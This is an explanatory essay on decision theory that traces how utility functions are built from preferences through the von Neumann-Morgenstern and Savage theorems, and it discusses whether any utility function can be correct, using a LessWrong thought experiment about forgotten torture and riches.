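# Where Utility Functions Come From, and Whether Any of Them Is Correct

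## The puzzle of forgotten torture and riches, and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are uncertain about the outcomes. Its central tool is the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent can use these numbers to compare two risky options by calculating the average utility of each, weighted by probability, and choosing the option with the higher average. Economists use this method to explain things like the demand for insurance, and many philosophers treat it as an account of rational action.

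The meaning of "utility" has changed over time. Thoma's *Decision Theory* starts the history with Blaise Pascal, who averaged sums of money when he worked on gambling problems in 1654. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money in 1738 with something closer to the satisfaction that money brings, and the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain. These writers started with a quantity and held that a sensible person prefers whatever gives more of it. Economists later made preference the basic notion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early 20th century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should make do with rankings. When Frank Ramsey, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, brought back numerical utility, they built the numbers out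 of preferences. People still dispute whether such numbers measure anything in the person, and whether a person could have the wrong ones.

### Two slaps, or a hell that nobody remembers

Both disputes come up in a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Expected utility and utility after time* (Metus, 2012). Metus imagined an offer from Omega, an immensely powerful being who appears in many of the forum's thought experiments. Under the first option, Omega slaps a person twice. Their face hurts for a couple of minutes, they remember it, and Omega pays them exactly enough to make up for the discomfort, plus one cent. Under the second, Omega puts the person through hell for a finite time. Their worst fears come true, they cannot tell the ordeal from reality, and the pain is the worst they will ever feel. Omega then deletes every memory of it and gives them practically unlimited money.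 Anyone who refuses to choose gets hell forever.

Metus assigned values to the options before anybody chose. The slaps are worth one cent "by construction". The hell has a negative value because Metus stipulated that the money would not quite make up for the suffering if the person remembered it. The slaps therefore have the higher value. But a person who picks whichever option will leave their future self feeling best would choose the hell, since that future self is enormously rich and has no idea that anything happened. Metus found no satisfying way out. In a footnote to the post, Metus concedes that the arithmetic may be the weak point, because it is unclear whether one should simply add up the good and the bad or allow for the forgetting first.

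A commenter called The_Duck replied that nobody can tell a person which of the two options to prefer. In The_Duck's view, the person has to decide which they prefer, and how much. Only then can anyone construct a utility function that reflects the decision and use it to work out which other bets the person should take. The_Duck held that there is no correct answer to what the utility function should be, and that people may prefer the hell, the amnesia and the riches if they like.

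So Metus derived the choice from the numbers, while The_Duck worked in the opposite direction. The difference shows when Omega *measures* the discomfort of the slaps, which makes sense only if the discomfort has an amount that doesn't depend on what the person would choose. The_Duck's procedure doesn't require such an amount.

### Outcomes, preferences and lotteries

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. Thoma reports a test for this from the philosopher James Joyce. If the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some added circumstance to the same outcome without it, the description left out something that matters to the agent.

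"The person is rich" fails the test for anyone who would rather be rich without first spending time in hell. "Hell, then riches" also fails it for anyone who cares whether they remember the hell. This is a problem for Metus, who reached the negative value by supposing that the person remembers, whereas in Omega's offer the person forgets. The stipulated value therefore belongs to an outcome that Omega isn't offering. It applies to the real offer only if forgetting makes no difference to the total, and Metus was unsure whether it does.

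A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. An agent who ranks two options equally is indifferent between them. Preferences belong to someone, so "she prefers riches to slaps" is a different claim from "riches are better than slaps", which could be true or false whatever anyone wanted. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable or more worth choosing, and they use that judgement to explain what people choose. In the "revealed preference" tradition in economics, however, preferences only represent choices or dispositions to choose. Everyone facing Omega's threat of eternal hell will pick something, so on the choice reading everyone has a preference or is indifferent. On the judgement reading, a person might grab an option in a panic and have no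 view about which is better.

A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. If a lottery L yields outcomes O₁ to Oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and u is the utility function, then the expected utility of L is

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

In Thoma's example, an agent decides whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. There is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy. If it is, the year will have utility 200. If it isn't, storms will damage it and the year will have utility 20. Staying at home has utility 100 either way. The boat's expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against 100 for home, so an agent who maximises expected utility chooses the boat.

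Each of Omega's two options leads to one outcome for certain, so a ranking of the outcomes is enough to choose between them. Lotteries matter because choosing between them requires numbers that carry more information than a ranking.

### What kind of scale utility has

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales of measurement by how the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the hardness of minerals as the classic example. Any set of numbers will do, provided that harder minerals get higher ones. On an interval scale, the sizes of the gaps between numbers matter too, and his example was everyday temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, so the conversion between them has the form x′ = ax + b, where a is positive.

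The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses two temperatures to show which comparisons still hold after converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 degrees Celsius is 68. The second number is double the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on these scales. Comparisons between differences still hold. The rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees. On a ratio scale, such as length, the zero is fixed, so "twice as long" makes sense in any unit.

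Ordinal utilities only rank outcomes, which isn't enough to compare options by expected utility. Suppose someone changes the value of a year on a sound boat from 200 to 150. The sound boat still ranks first, then home, then the damaged boat. But the boat's average falls to 85, below the 100 for staying at home, so the recommendation changes from the boat to home. If utility were only a ranking, both sets of numbers would be equally good, and there would be no fact about which option has the higher expected utility.

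An interval scale avoids this problem. Replacing every u with au + b, where a is positive, changes each option's expected utility from EU to a·EU + b, because the probabilities add up to 1. The same change applies to every option, so their order stays the same. For instance, doubling the numbers in the boat example and adding 30 gives 250 for the boat and 230 for home. Expected utility therefore needs an interval scale but not a ratio scale.

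As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an option has no absolute utility without further assumptions, because its number is fixed only relative to the numbers of other options. So in Metus's numbers, calling the second option "negative" means nothing until someone picks a zero. The natural choice is the life the person would have led if Omega had stayed away, so that "negative" means "worse than that life".

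The conventional zero and unit of utility do not show that utility is unreal. The zero of the Celsius scale is also conventional, but some days really are hotter than others. Stevens added that temperature on the Absolute scale, which has a true zero, is probably a ratio scale, so the conventions of a thermometer did not show how much structure there was in heat. The conventions do show that numbers always stand for some non-numerical fact, so it is fair to ask what fact about a person makes a given assignment of utilities the right one.

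### Where the numbers come from, and whether any are correct

That question has two parts, which people easily confuse. One is where a utility function comes from. Buchak's *Decision Theory* divides this part into two disputes. The first is whether preferences *define* a person's utility function or merely help us *discover* it. The second, among those who say "define", is whether the function refers to anything psychologically real, such as strength of desire, or is just a convenient way to write the preferences down.

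The other part is whether a person's utilities can be right or wrong. Knowing where utilities come from does not settle this. A person could believe that desires have real, measurable strengths and that no desire is ever mistaken, or that utilities only summarise preferences and that some preferences are foolish. When a reader of Metus's post said they would happily take the hell and the money, and described this as a purely personal utility, another commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, objected that being able to make and carry out a decision is separate from being able to find decisions that are reliably correct.

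"Correct" can mean at least four things here, and The_Duck's claim that there is no correct answer is more plausible for some meanings than for others.

A utility function can be correct in the sense that it fits the agent's preferences. If a person prefers hell and riches to the slaps, any function that gives the slaps a higher number is wrong. The_Duck accepted this kind of correctness, since the procedure was meant to produce a function that accurately reflects what the person decided.

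Or it may match the strength of the agent's desires. Someone might dread pain far more than they want money, yet take the riches out of bravado. Numbers that fit this choice would not match the strength of their desires. Buchak observes that for those who think utility exists independently of preference, an agent could maximise the expectation of *some* function without maximising the expectation of their own utility function, so they need an extra principle to connect the two. A philosopher who denies that desires have strengths apart from preferences will not recognise this as a second standard.

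A utility function might also match what the agent would want if fully informed. People who have never been tortured may misjudge how bad it is, and people who have never been rich may expect too much of wealth. This standard is awkward to apply to Metus's case because only Metus had first-hand knowledge of the hell, and Omega has removed that knowledge.

Finally, the numbers may match what is good, either for the agent or overall. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists use "utility" both for a function that represents preferences and for a person's wellbeing, and move from one to the other without argument. He illustrates the difference with a deliberately silly supposition that the goodness of a day is the number of hours one spends thinking about philosophy. A person might prefer one hour for certain to an even chance of two hours or none. If no hours is 0 and two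 hours is 1, numbers that represent this preference must put one hour above 0.5, for example at 0.6. The goodness of one hour is exactly 0.5 on this scale. Both numbers are correct, but 0.6 represents the person's preferences, so it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of how good the hour was.

### Four positions and a clash of labels

Constructivists define utility in terms of preferences and hold that it merely summarizes them. Realists hold that utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, that exists independently of preferences and that we discover through them. Functionalists take a middle view and hold that utility is a real mental state whose nature depends partly on its role in producing preferences. Permissivists about preferences hold that it is irrational to have inconsistent preferences, but that no preference is irrational because of its content.

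Permissivism is a view about correctness, and it can be combined with any of the other three views, which are about origin. The split among those three partly follows academic discipline. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, finds that typically philosophers regard utilities as psychologically real and economists regard them as mere representations of preferences. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, side with the philosophers and compare mental states such as preferences to electrons, which physicists accept as real although nobody observes them directly.

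Buchak and Thoma draw the line between constructivism and realism in different places. Buchak calls a view constructivist if it defines utility even partly by preferences, so she counts functionalism as both constructivist and realist. Thoma reserves "constructivist" for those who think utility is only a theoretical construct, and calls anyone who takes it to be strength of desire a realist. The definition of constructivism above follows Thoma. Buchak calls that narrower view "formalism".

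| What utility is | Buchak's label | Thoma's label |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of preferences and nothing more | Constructivist, formalist | Constructivist |
| A real mental state, defined partly by its role in preferences | Constructivist, psychological realist | Realist |
| A real quantity independent of preferences | Non-constructivist realist | Realist |

The_Duck's reply sounds constructivist as well as permissivist, though its instruction that people decide which option they prefer "and how much" can be read in two ways. A realist will take "how much" to mean the strength of a desire. A constructivist has to explain it using only further preferences, as The_Duck did by suggesting that we ask what chance of the hell and the riches the person would accept in exchange for the slaps.

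## How a utility function is built from preferences

The_Duck's question about acceptable risks is an informal version of a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They showed that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions, anyone who knows those preferences can work out a utility for every outcome, and the agent will always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. They included the proof as an appendix to the second edition.

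One of their examples shows why lotteries help. Someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. From this ranking alone, we can't tell whether coffee is nearly as good as tea or barely better than milk. We can find out more by asking whether they would rather have a cup of coffee or a glass that a coin toss will fill with either tea or milk. If they choose the coffee, the step from milk up to coffee is bigger than the step from coffee up to tea. The full method varies the odds of getting tea until the person is indifferent between the two options, which gives an exact number for where coffee falls between milk and tea.

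### The four axioms

In the usual notation, A ≻ B means the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B means the agent is indifferent between them, and A ≿ B means the agent either prefers A to B or is indifferent. The letters stand for lotteries, including those that yield a single outcome with probability 1. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
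|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | A ≿ B or B ≿ A |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | If A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred | For any C and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C |

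If an agent has complete preferences, then for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is indifferent between them, which is different from being unable to compare them. If its preferences are also transitive, they never form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Together, these conditions mean that the agent can rank all lotteries in one order, with ties.

The LessWrong post *Why you must maximize expected utility* illustrates continuity with an example. If someone prefers $50 to $40, there must be some nonzero chance of dying today small enough that they would accept it to get $50 instead of $40. People make similar trades when they drive an extra mile to save $10, since driving carries a small risk of death.

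The version of continuity in the table, which *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) also uses, supplies the break-even probability directly. Other writers start with an assumption that looks weaker, that if A ≻ B ≻ C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and another is worse. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* derives the break-even probability from this assumption by taking the upper limit of the chances of A at which the mixture is no better than B. If the mixture at that limit were worse than B, a slightly higher chance of A would also be worse, so the limit would have to be higher. If it were better than B, a slightly lower chance would also be better, so the limit would have to be lower. The mixture at the limit must therefore be as good as B.

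*Why you must maximize expected utility* illustrates independence with another example involving Omega, who plans to toss a fair coin and invites a person to bet on it by post. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega has left, in which case the person gets a book whatever they bet. Heads is the better bet if Omega is still there, and the bet makes no difference if Omega has left, so the person should bet on heads without knowing which is true. Independence requires them to ignore the 3% chance of a book when comparing the bets, because it is common to both. The probability p in the axiom has to be above 0 because at 0 both mixtures are C, and the agent is indifferent between them whatever they think of A and B.

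According to the HET Website, this familiar list of four axioms comes from N. E. Jensen in 1967, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list had no explicit independence axiom.

The proof also assumes that an agent doesn't care how the chances of an outcome come about, though many lists of the axioms leave this out. Suppose a fair coin is flipped, and heads wins a ticket with a 50% chance of a prize while tails wins nothing. The agent must treat this as a plain 25% chance of the prize. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this requirement as a fifth axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, instead defines a lottery as an assignment of probabilities to outcomes, which makes the two-stage gamble and the plain one the same object.

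*Why you must maximize expected utility* calls it "not at all a mild assumption" that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter, and not the method used to choose between them. A parent deciding which of two children gets an old car might like to toss a coin but hate to ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher who behaved better, even if each child has a 50% chance either way. The post's solution is to include the method in the outcome. "My younger child got the car because of a coin toss" and "my younger child got the car because of the teacher" then count as different outcomes, and the parent may prefer one to the other.

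### From preferences to numbers

An agent who satisfies the axioms can rank any finite set of outcomes from worst to best, because its preferences are complete and transitive. If the agent is indifferent between all the outcomes, they all get the same utility. Otherwise, the worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holidays as an example. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, so Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1. To find the number for Bangkok, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. By continuity, there is some chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok gets utility 3/4. If she were indifferent at a very small chance of Cardiff, Bangkok would be only slightly better than Amsterdam on this scale.

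The method works only if preferences are continuous. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent who ranks c between a and b but prefers c to every lottery between a and b. No probability makes the lottery exactly as good as c for this agent, so the method can't assign c a number.

Independence also implies that there is only one break-even chance. Imagine two lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets each. In the first, 80 tickets win Cardiff and 20 win Amsterdam. In the second, 75 win Cardiff and 25 win Amsterdam. The tickets can be numbered so that the lotteries differ on only five of them, which win Cardiff in the first lottery and Amsterdam in the second. The traveller prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, so by independence she prefers the first lottery. The same argument works for any two chances. A higher chance of the best outcome is always better, so two different chances can't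 both be as good as Bangkok.

Now suppose a travel company runs a draw with a 40% chance of Bangkok, a 20% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam. Replace the trip to Bangkok with a ticket for the lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The traveller is indifferent between that ticket and Bangkok, so by independence she is indifferent between the old draw and the new one. The new draw contains only Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the total chance of Cardiff is

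0.20 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.50.

So the draw is exactly as good as an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. Its expected utility is necessarily 0.50 as well (0.40 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.40 × 0).

In general, let a lottery L yield outcomes O₁ to Oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The agent is indifferent between each outcome Oᵢ and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability u(Oᵢ) and the worst outcome otherwise. Swap the outcomes for these lotteries one at a time. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each swap, and by transitivity, to the whole series of swaps. When every swap is complete, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the total chance of the best one is

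p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ) = EU(L).

The agent is therefore indifferent between any lottery L and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability EU(L) and the worst outcome otherwise. Since the agent always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, it prefers L to another lottery M exactly when EU(L) is greater than EU(M).

The formula is an average because an outcome's utility, on the scale from 0 to 1, is a chance of getting the best outcome, and chances in a two-stage gamble combine by multiplying and adding. The agent needn't do any arithmetic or want to maximise anything.

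The proof also answers a charge of circularity. Reading the 3/4 as Bangkok's utility seems to assume that the traveller already judges lotteries by expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that the method applies the expected utility principle "backwards", from choices to desires, and compares this to other measurements, which also rely on assumptions about how a hidden quantity relates to observable ones. But the proof doesn't need to assume the principle, because the four axioms (with the reduction of compound lotteries) mention only preferences and probabilities.

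Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies all four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because numbers come in a single order. Continuity holds because a weighted average of two numbers can take any value between them. Independence holds because multiplying EU(A) and EU(B) by the same positive probability p, then adding (1 − p)·EU(C) to each, doesn't change their order.

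This kind of result, called a representation theorem, shows that preferences that obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Li proved the existence and uniqueness of the utility function in the Lean 4 proof checker, and Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, used the Isabelle/HOL proof checker to show that the axioms are necessary and sufficient. The mathematics is settled, but philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent has to obey the axioms and what the utility numbers measure.

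### Why only the zero and the unit are free

The choice of 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5 instead, Bangkok has to get 4, because 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Each new number equals four times the old one plus 1. Any change of the form u′ = au + b, where a is positive, keeps every lottery in the same order.

No other change does. Suppose that u and u′ both represent the agent's preferences by their expected values, and let q be the break-even chance for some outcome O. Then u(O) = q·u(best) + (1 − q)·u(worst), which rearranges to

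q = [u(O) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)].

The same equation holds with u′ in place of u, and q is the same number in both because it comes from the agent's preferences. Setting the two fractions equal and solving for u′(O) gives u′(O) = a·u(O) + b, where a = [u′(best) − u′(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)]. Both functions assign a higher number to the best outcome than to the worst, so a is positive. If a were negative, u′ would rank the lotteries in reverse order.

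For example, squaring the holiday numbers would keep their ranking but lower Bangkok to 0.5625, while the lottery that the traveller finds equally good would stay at 0.75.

The ratio between two differences in utility stays the same when the scale changes. Another LessWrong post, *Pinpointing Utility*, illustrates this by setting a normal day at zero and using one tasty sandwich as the unit. Suppose someone is indifferent between a guaranteed sandwich and a 1/500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale, and also between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of the usual rain. A day as a whale is then worth 500 sandwiches, and a sunny day is worth 3⅓. They must therefore be indifferent between certain sun and a 1/150 chance of being a whale, even though nobody asked them about that choice.

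*Pinpointing Utility* stresses that each utility belongs to a whole outcome. The axioms do not justify adding the utility of a sandwich to the utility of a sunny day and treating the sum as the utility of having both. Similarly, calling an outcome "worth 500 sandwiches" does not mean it is as good as eating 500 sandwiches in a day, which would be terrible.

The same post describes a person in hell who has to choose between terrible options. Assigning a utility of 1 to the least bad option and 0 to the worst removes every negative number without changing the person's choice.

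Each person's scale also has its own a and b, so one person's numbers cannot be compared with another's. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two travellers both put Bangkok at 3/4, and the method does not distinguish them even though the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

### The_Duck's numbers worked through

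In the comment under Metus's post, The_Duck suggested a utility of −100 for torture-then-riches (the hell, the amnesia and the money) and +1 for slaps with money. The_Duck based these numbers on a person who would accept at most a 1% chance of torture-then-riches in exchange for the slaps with money. The_Duck didn't say which outcome has utility 0, but the numbers make sense if it is the status quo, in which Omega never turns up.

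Suppose that the outcomes exclude each other, so that the person gets either torture-then-riches or slaps with money, and never both. Let p be the chance of torture at which a lottery between the two is exactly as good as the status quo. Then

−100p + 1·(1 − p) = 0,

so p = 1/101, or about 0.99%. This is slightly below The_Duck's 1%. At exactly 1%, the lottery is worth −1 + 0.99 = −0.01, so the person should turn it down.

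The 1% would be exact if the person received the slaps and the money for certain, also ran a risk p of torture, and the utilities added up. The total would then be 1 − 100p, which is zero at p = 1%. But this assumes that a new outcome, getting both of Omega's treatments, is worth −99. The person might well value it that way, but only a further preference could establish this. If the outcomes exclude each other instead, someone who breaks even at exactly 1% has a utility of −99 for torture-then-riches. The difference hardly matters in practice, but it shows how strictly the preferences determine the numbers.

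The construction produces The_Duck's scale without starting from any utilities. Torture-then-riches is the worst of the three outcomes and gets 0, while slaps with money is the best and gets 1. The status quo gets 100/101 because the person is indifferent between it and a lottery with a 100/101 chance of slaps with money and a 1/101 chance of torture-then-riches. Multiplying these numbers by 101 and subtracting 100 gives −100 for torture-then-riches, 0 for the status quo and 1 for slaps with money.

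Suppose the person likes a new prize better than the slaps with money, and is indifferent between the slaps with money for certain and an even chance of the prize or the status quo. The slaps with money are worth 1 and the status quo is worth 0, so half of the prize's utility must equal 1, and the prize is worth 2. The earlier numbers can stay the same even though the prize is now the best outcome.

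These preferences settle choices that the person has never considered. Take a lottery with a 1% chance of torture-then-riches and a 99% chance of the prize. Its expected utility is

0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 2 = 0.98.

The person should prefer this lottery to the status quo, which has a utility of 0, but should refuse it if they can have slaps with money, which has a utility of 1. The second comparison is close, and the lottery would be the better choice if the chance of torture fell from 1% to below 1/102, or about 0.98%.

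Multiplying every utility by 3 and adding 7 changes all the numbers but none of these choices. The lottery's expected utility becomes 0.01 × (−293) + 0.99 × 13 = 9.94, still between the status quo at 7 and the slaps with money at 10. The break-even chance of torture is still 1/101, since −293p + 10(1 − p) equals 7 when p = 1/101.

| Option | First agent, u | First agent, 3u + 7 | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
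| Torture-then-riches | −100 | −293 | 50 |
| Status quo | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Slaps with money | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Prize | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 1% torture-then-riches, 99% prize | 0.98 | 9.94 | 2.48 |

The second agent in the table agrees with the first about everything except torture-then-riches, which they would love to have. They are indifferent between slaps with money for certain and a 2% chance of torture-then-riches with the status quo otherwise, so torture-then-riches is worth +50 to them. The 1% chance of torture therefore makes the lottery *better* for them than the prize on its own. Yet both agents rank every lottery by expected utility, so both satisfy all four axioms. Anyone who thinks one of them is mistaken needs a reason other than inconsistency.

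### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

A third agent ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the first: the prize, slaps with money, the status quo, and torture-then-riches. But this agent finds torture-then-riches less dreadful, giving it a utility of −10. The lottery with a 1% chance of it is then worth −0.1 + 1.98 = 1.88, so the third agent, unlike the first, takes the lottery over the slaps with money. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the two agents' rankings alone.

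An agent's preferences determine a utility function up to the choice of a and b only if they include preferences between lotteries. HET Website notes that this reverses Daniel Bernoulli's order. Bernoulli started with the utility people get from outcomes and derived the value of a gamble from it, whereas for von Neumann and Morgenstern, preferences between lotteries come first logically and preferences between outcomes follow from them. HET Website also notes that this looks bizarre, since people eat apples and not probabilities. But a preference between two certain outcomes is a special case of a preference between lotteries, so the theory still covers it.

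The theory requires infinitely many preferences, because there are infinitely many lotteries between even two outcomes. But finding the utilities takes only a few of these preferences. With four outcomes, two of the utilities can be chosen freely, and one break-even chance determines each of the other two. The first agent's break-even chances were 1/101 and 1/2. If the agent satisfies the axioms, these two chances and the agent's ranking of the outcomes determine how they will choose between any two lotteries over the four outcomes. If their actual choices differ, they have violated at least one axiom, and no utility function of this kind describes them.

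### Deriving the probabilities too

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the probabilities were known, as they are in a casino. In ordinary life nobody knows the exact chance that a boat is seaworthy, so people rely on how confident they are that it is. Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to derive both this confidence and the utilities from preferences.

Ramsey's method starts with a proposition the agent doesn't care about in itself, for instance that the number of stars is even. We offer the traveller "Cardiff if the number is even, Amsterdam if it is odd" and then the same gamble with the cities reversed. If she is indifferent between the two gambles, although she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, she must think even and odd are equally likely, so the proposition can serve as a fair coin. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, a city she finds exactly as good as this gamble,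 perhaps Dublin, has utility 1/2. If she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a similar gamble between Dublin and Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 3/4. Further gambles fill in the rest of the scale.

Once the utilities are known, they can be used to measure her confidence in anything else. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and "Cardiff if the rail strike ends, Amsterdam if it doesn't". Bangkok is worth 0.75, so her probability that the strike will end must be 0.75. In general, if she is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that yields B if X is true and C if it is false, her probability for X is

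P(X) = [u(A) − u(C)] / [u(B) − u(C)].

Elliott calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*. The method fails if the agent has no neutral proposition to use like a coin toss, or no outcome halfway between two others.

Leonard Savage gave a fuller treatment in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage's agent chooses between acts, and each act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, results in a comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Savage defined one event as more likely than another for an agent if the agent would rather win a prize when the first event happens than win the same prize when the second does. This definition works only if the size of the prize doesn't affect which event the agent bets on, so Savage made that an axiom. Another axiom, the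 sure-thing principle, takes the place of independence. It requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore any state in which they have the same outcome.

So far this only ranks events by likelihood. To get numbers, Savage assumed that the agent can divide the possible states into arbitrarily unlikely events, for instance by imagining a long run of coin tosses. If the agent regards the coin as fair, an event it thinks less likely than one head but more likely than two heads in a row has a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. Longer runs narrow the range. Once events have probabilities, acts can be treated as lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the utilities. An agent who satisfies all six of Savage's axioms has exactly one probability function, and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of a and b.

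To get this result, Savage's agent needs preferences about some very strange acts. Every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act, including one that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Richard Jeffrey's later theory doesn't need such acts. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences in Jeffrey's theory can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two things is more likely, and the utilities are no longer unique up to a and b.

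## The view that utility only summarises preferences

When the traveller's preferences give Bangkok a utility of 3/4, a constructivist thinks the number only records that she would swap Bangkok for a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, and doesn't measure any further quantity in her. Economists came to this view because they wanted to keep using utility while relying only on evidence they could check.

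According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Pareto and the economists who followed him, known as ordinalists, argued that people's choices are the only secure basis for judgements about utility. We can see a person choose tea over coffee, but not that the tea gives them five units of satisfaction and the coffee three. This was a problem for expected utility theory, which needs more than a ranking of options. Moscati writes in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that most economists accepted Bernoulli's version of the theory, with some reservations, from the 1870s to the 1910s, but that it had few supporters left by the early 1940s.

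Von Neumann and Morgenstern rescued the theory in 1944 by deriving the gaps between utilities from preferences between lotteries, which an ordinalist could accept as evidence like any other preference. They wrote that they had "practically defined" numerical utility as the quantity that can legitimately be averaged by probability. Savage's theorem later allowed probabilities to be derived from preferences too. Thoma's *Decision Theory* explains that these theorems encouraged many decision theorists to regard utility and probability functions as convenient ways of writing preferences down, and that Savage presented his own theory this way.

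### The dispute over what the function measures

Many economists at first saw von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a step backwards. HET Website's *The Early Debates* names Paul Samuelson in 1950 and William Baumol in 1951 among those who condemned it for seeming to bring back the measurable utility that Pareto had removed. Their objection had some basis, because the sizes of the utility gaps between outcomes do matter in the formula. The theorem's defenders replied that these gaps come from preferences between lotteries, and that those preferences are only a ranking.

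The traveller's example shows how both claims can be true. Squaring the utilities of the cities misdescribes her preferences between lotteries, but squaring the totals *after* averaging leaves the ranking unchanged. The travel company's draw and an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam both go from 0.50 to 0.25, while Bangkok goes from 0.75 to 0.5625 and still ranks first. The totals for lotteries only need to be in the right order, but the numbers for outcomes must also produce that order when averaged. In 1958 Baumol described the result as a "cardinal utility which is ordinal".

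Samuelson changed his mind much sooner. Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, reconstructs the change from letters between Samuelson, Savage, Milton Friedman and Jacob Marschak. Samuelson wrote three papers against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms between mid-April and early May 1950, but by 1952 he firmly supported the theory. Marschak stated the independence axiom explicitly in 1950, and Samuelson did so independently in 1952. That same year, Edmond Malinvaud showed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's original axioms already implied it.

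Some economists thought this axiom unreasonable because goods can complement each other. For instance, vouchers for London theatres make a flight to London more attractive. HET Website answers that in a lottery a person gets either the vouchers or the flight, never both. The dispute was now about whether people's preferences fit the axiom, which both sides could debate without deciding whether satisfaction is measurable.

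Friedman and Savage had already defended expected utility in 1948, as a way of predicting behaviour. They wanted to explain why the same person might buy insurance, which reduces risk, and lottery tickets, which add to it. They proposed a utility curve for income that bends one way and then the other, so that an expected-utility maximiser would buy both. They suggested that people might choose *as if* they had calculated expected utilities, without claiming that anybody consults such a curve. Similarly, a theorist can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that the player knows the equations for the paths of the balls, even if he never studied mathematics.

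Moscati still favours an as-if reading, and extends it to prospect theory, the rival model that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Supporters of prospect theory usually regard it as more realistic about psychology. The as-if claim is weaker than constructivism, though, because someone could accept that people don't do the sums and still believe that people's desires have strengths, which the sums happen to match.

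R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa went further in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). Its list of common fallacies about utility begins with the claim that a person prefers one lottery to another because it has the higher utility. Luce and Raiffa held instead that "because A is preferred to B, we assign A the higher utility." They saw no need to assume an underlying utility function in the person, since they were trying only to represent the preferences, not to explain them.

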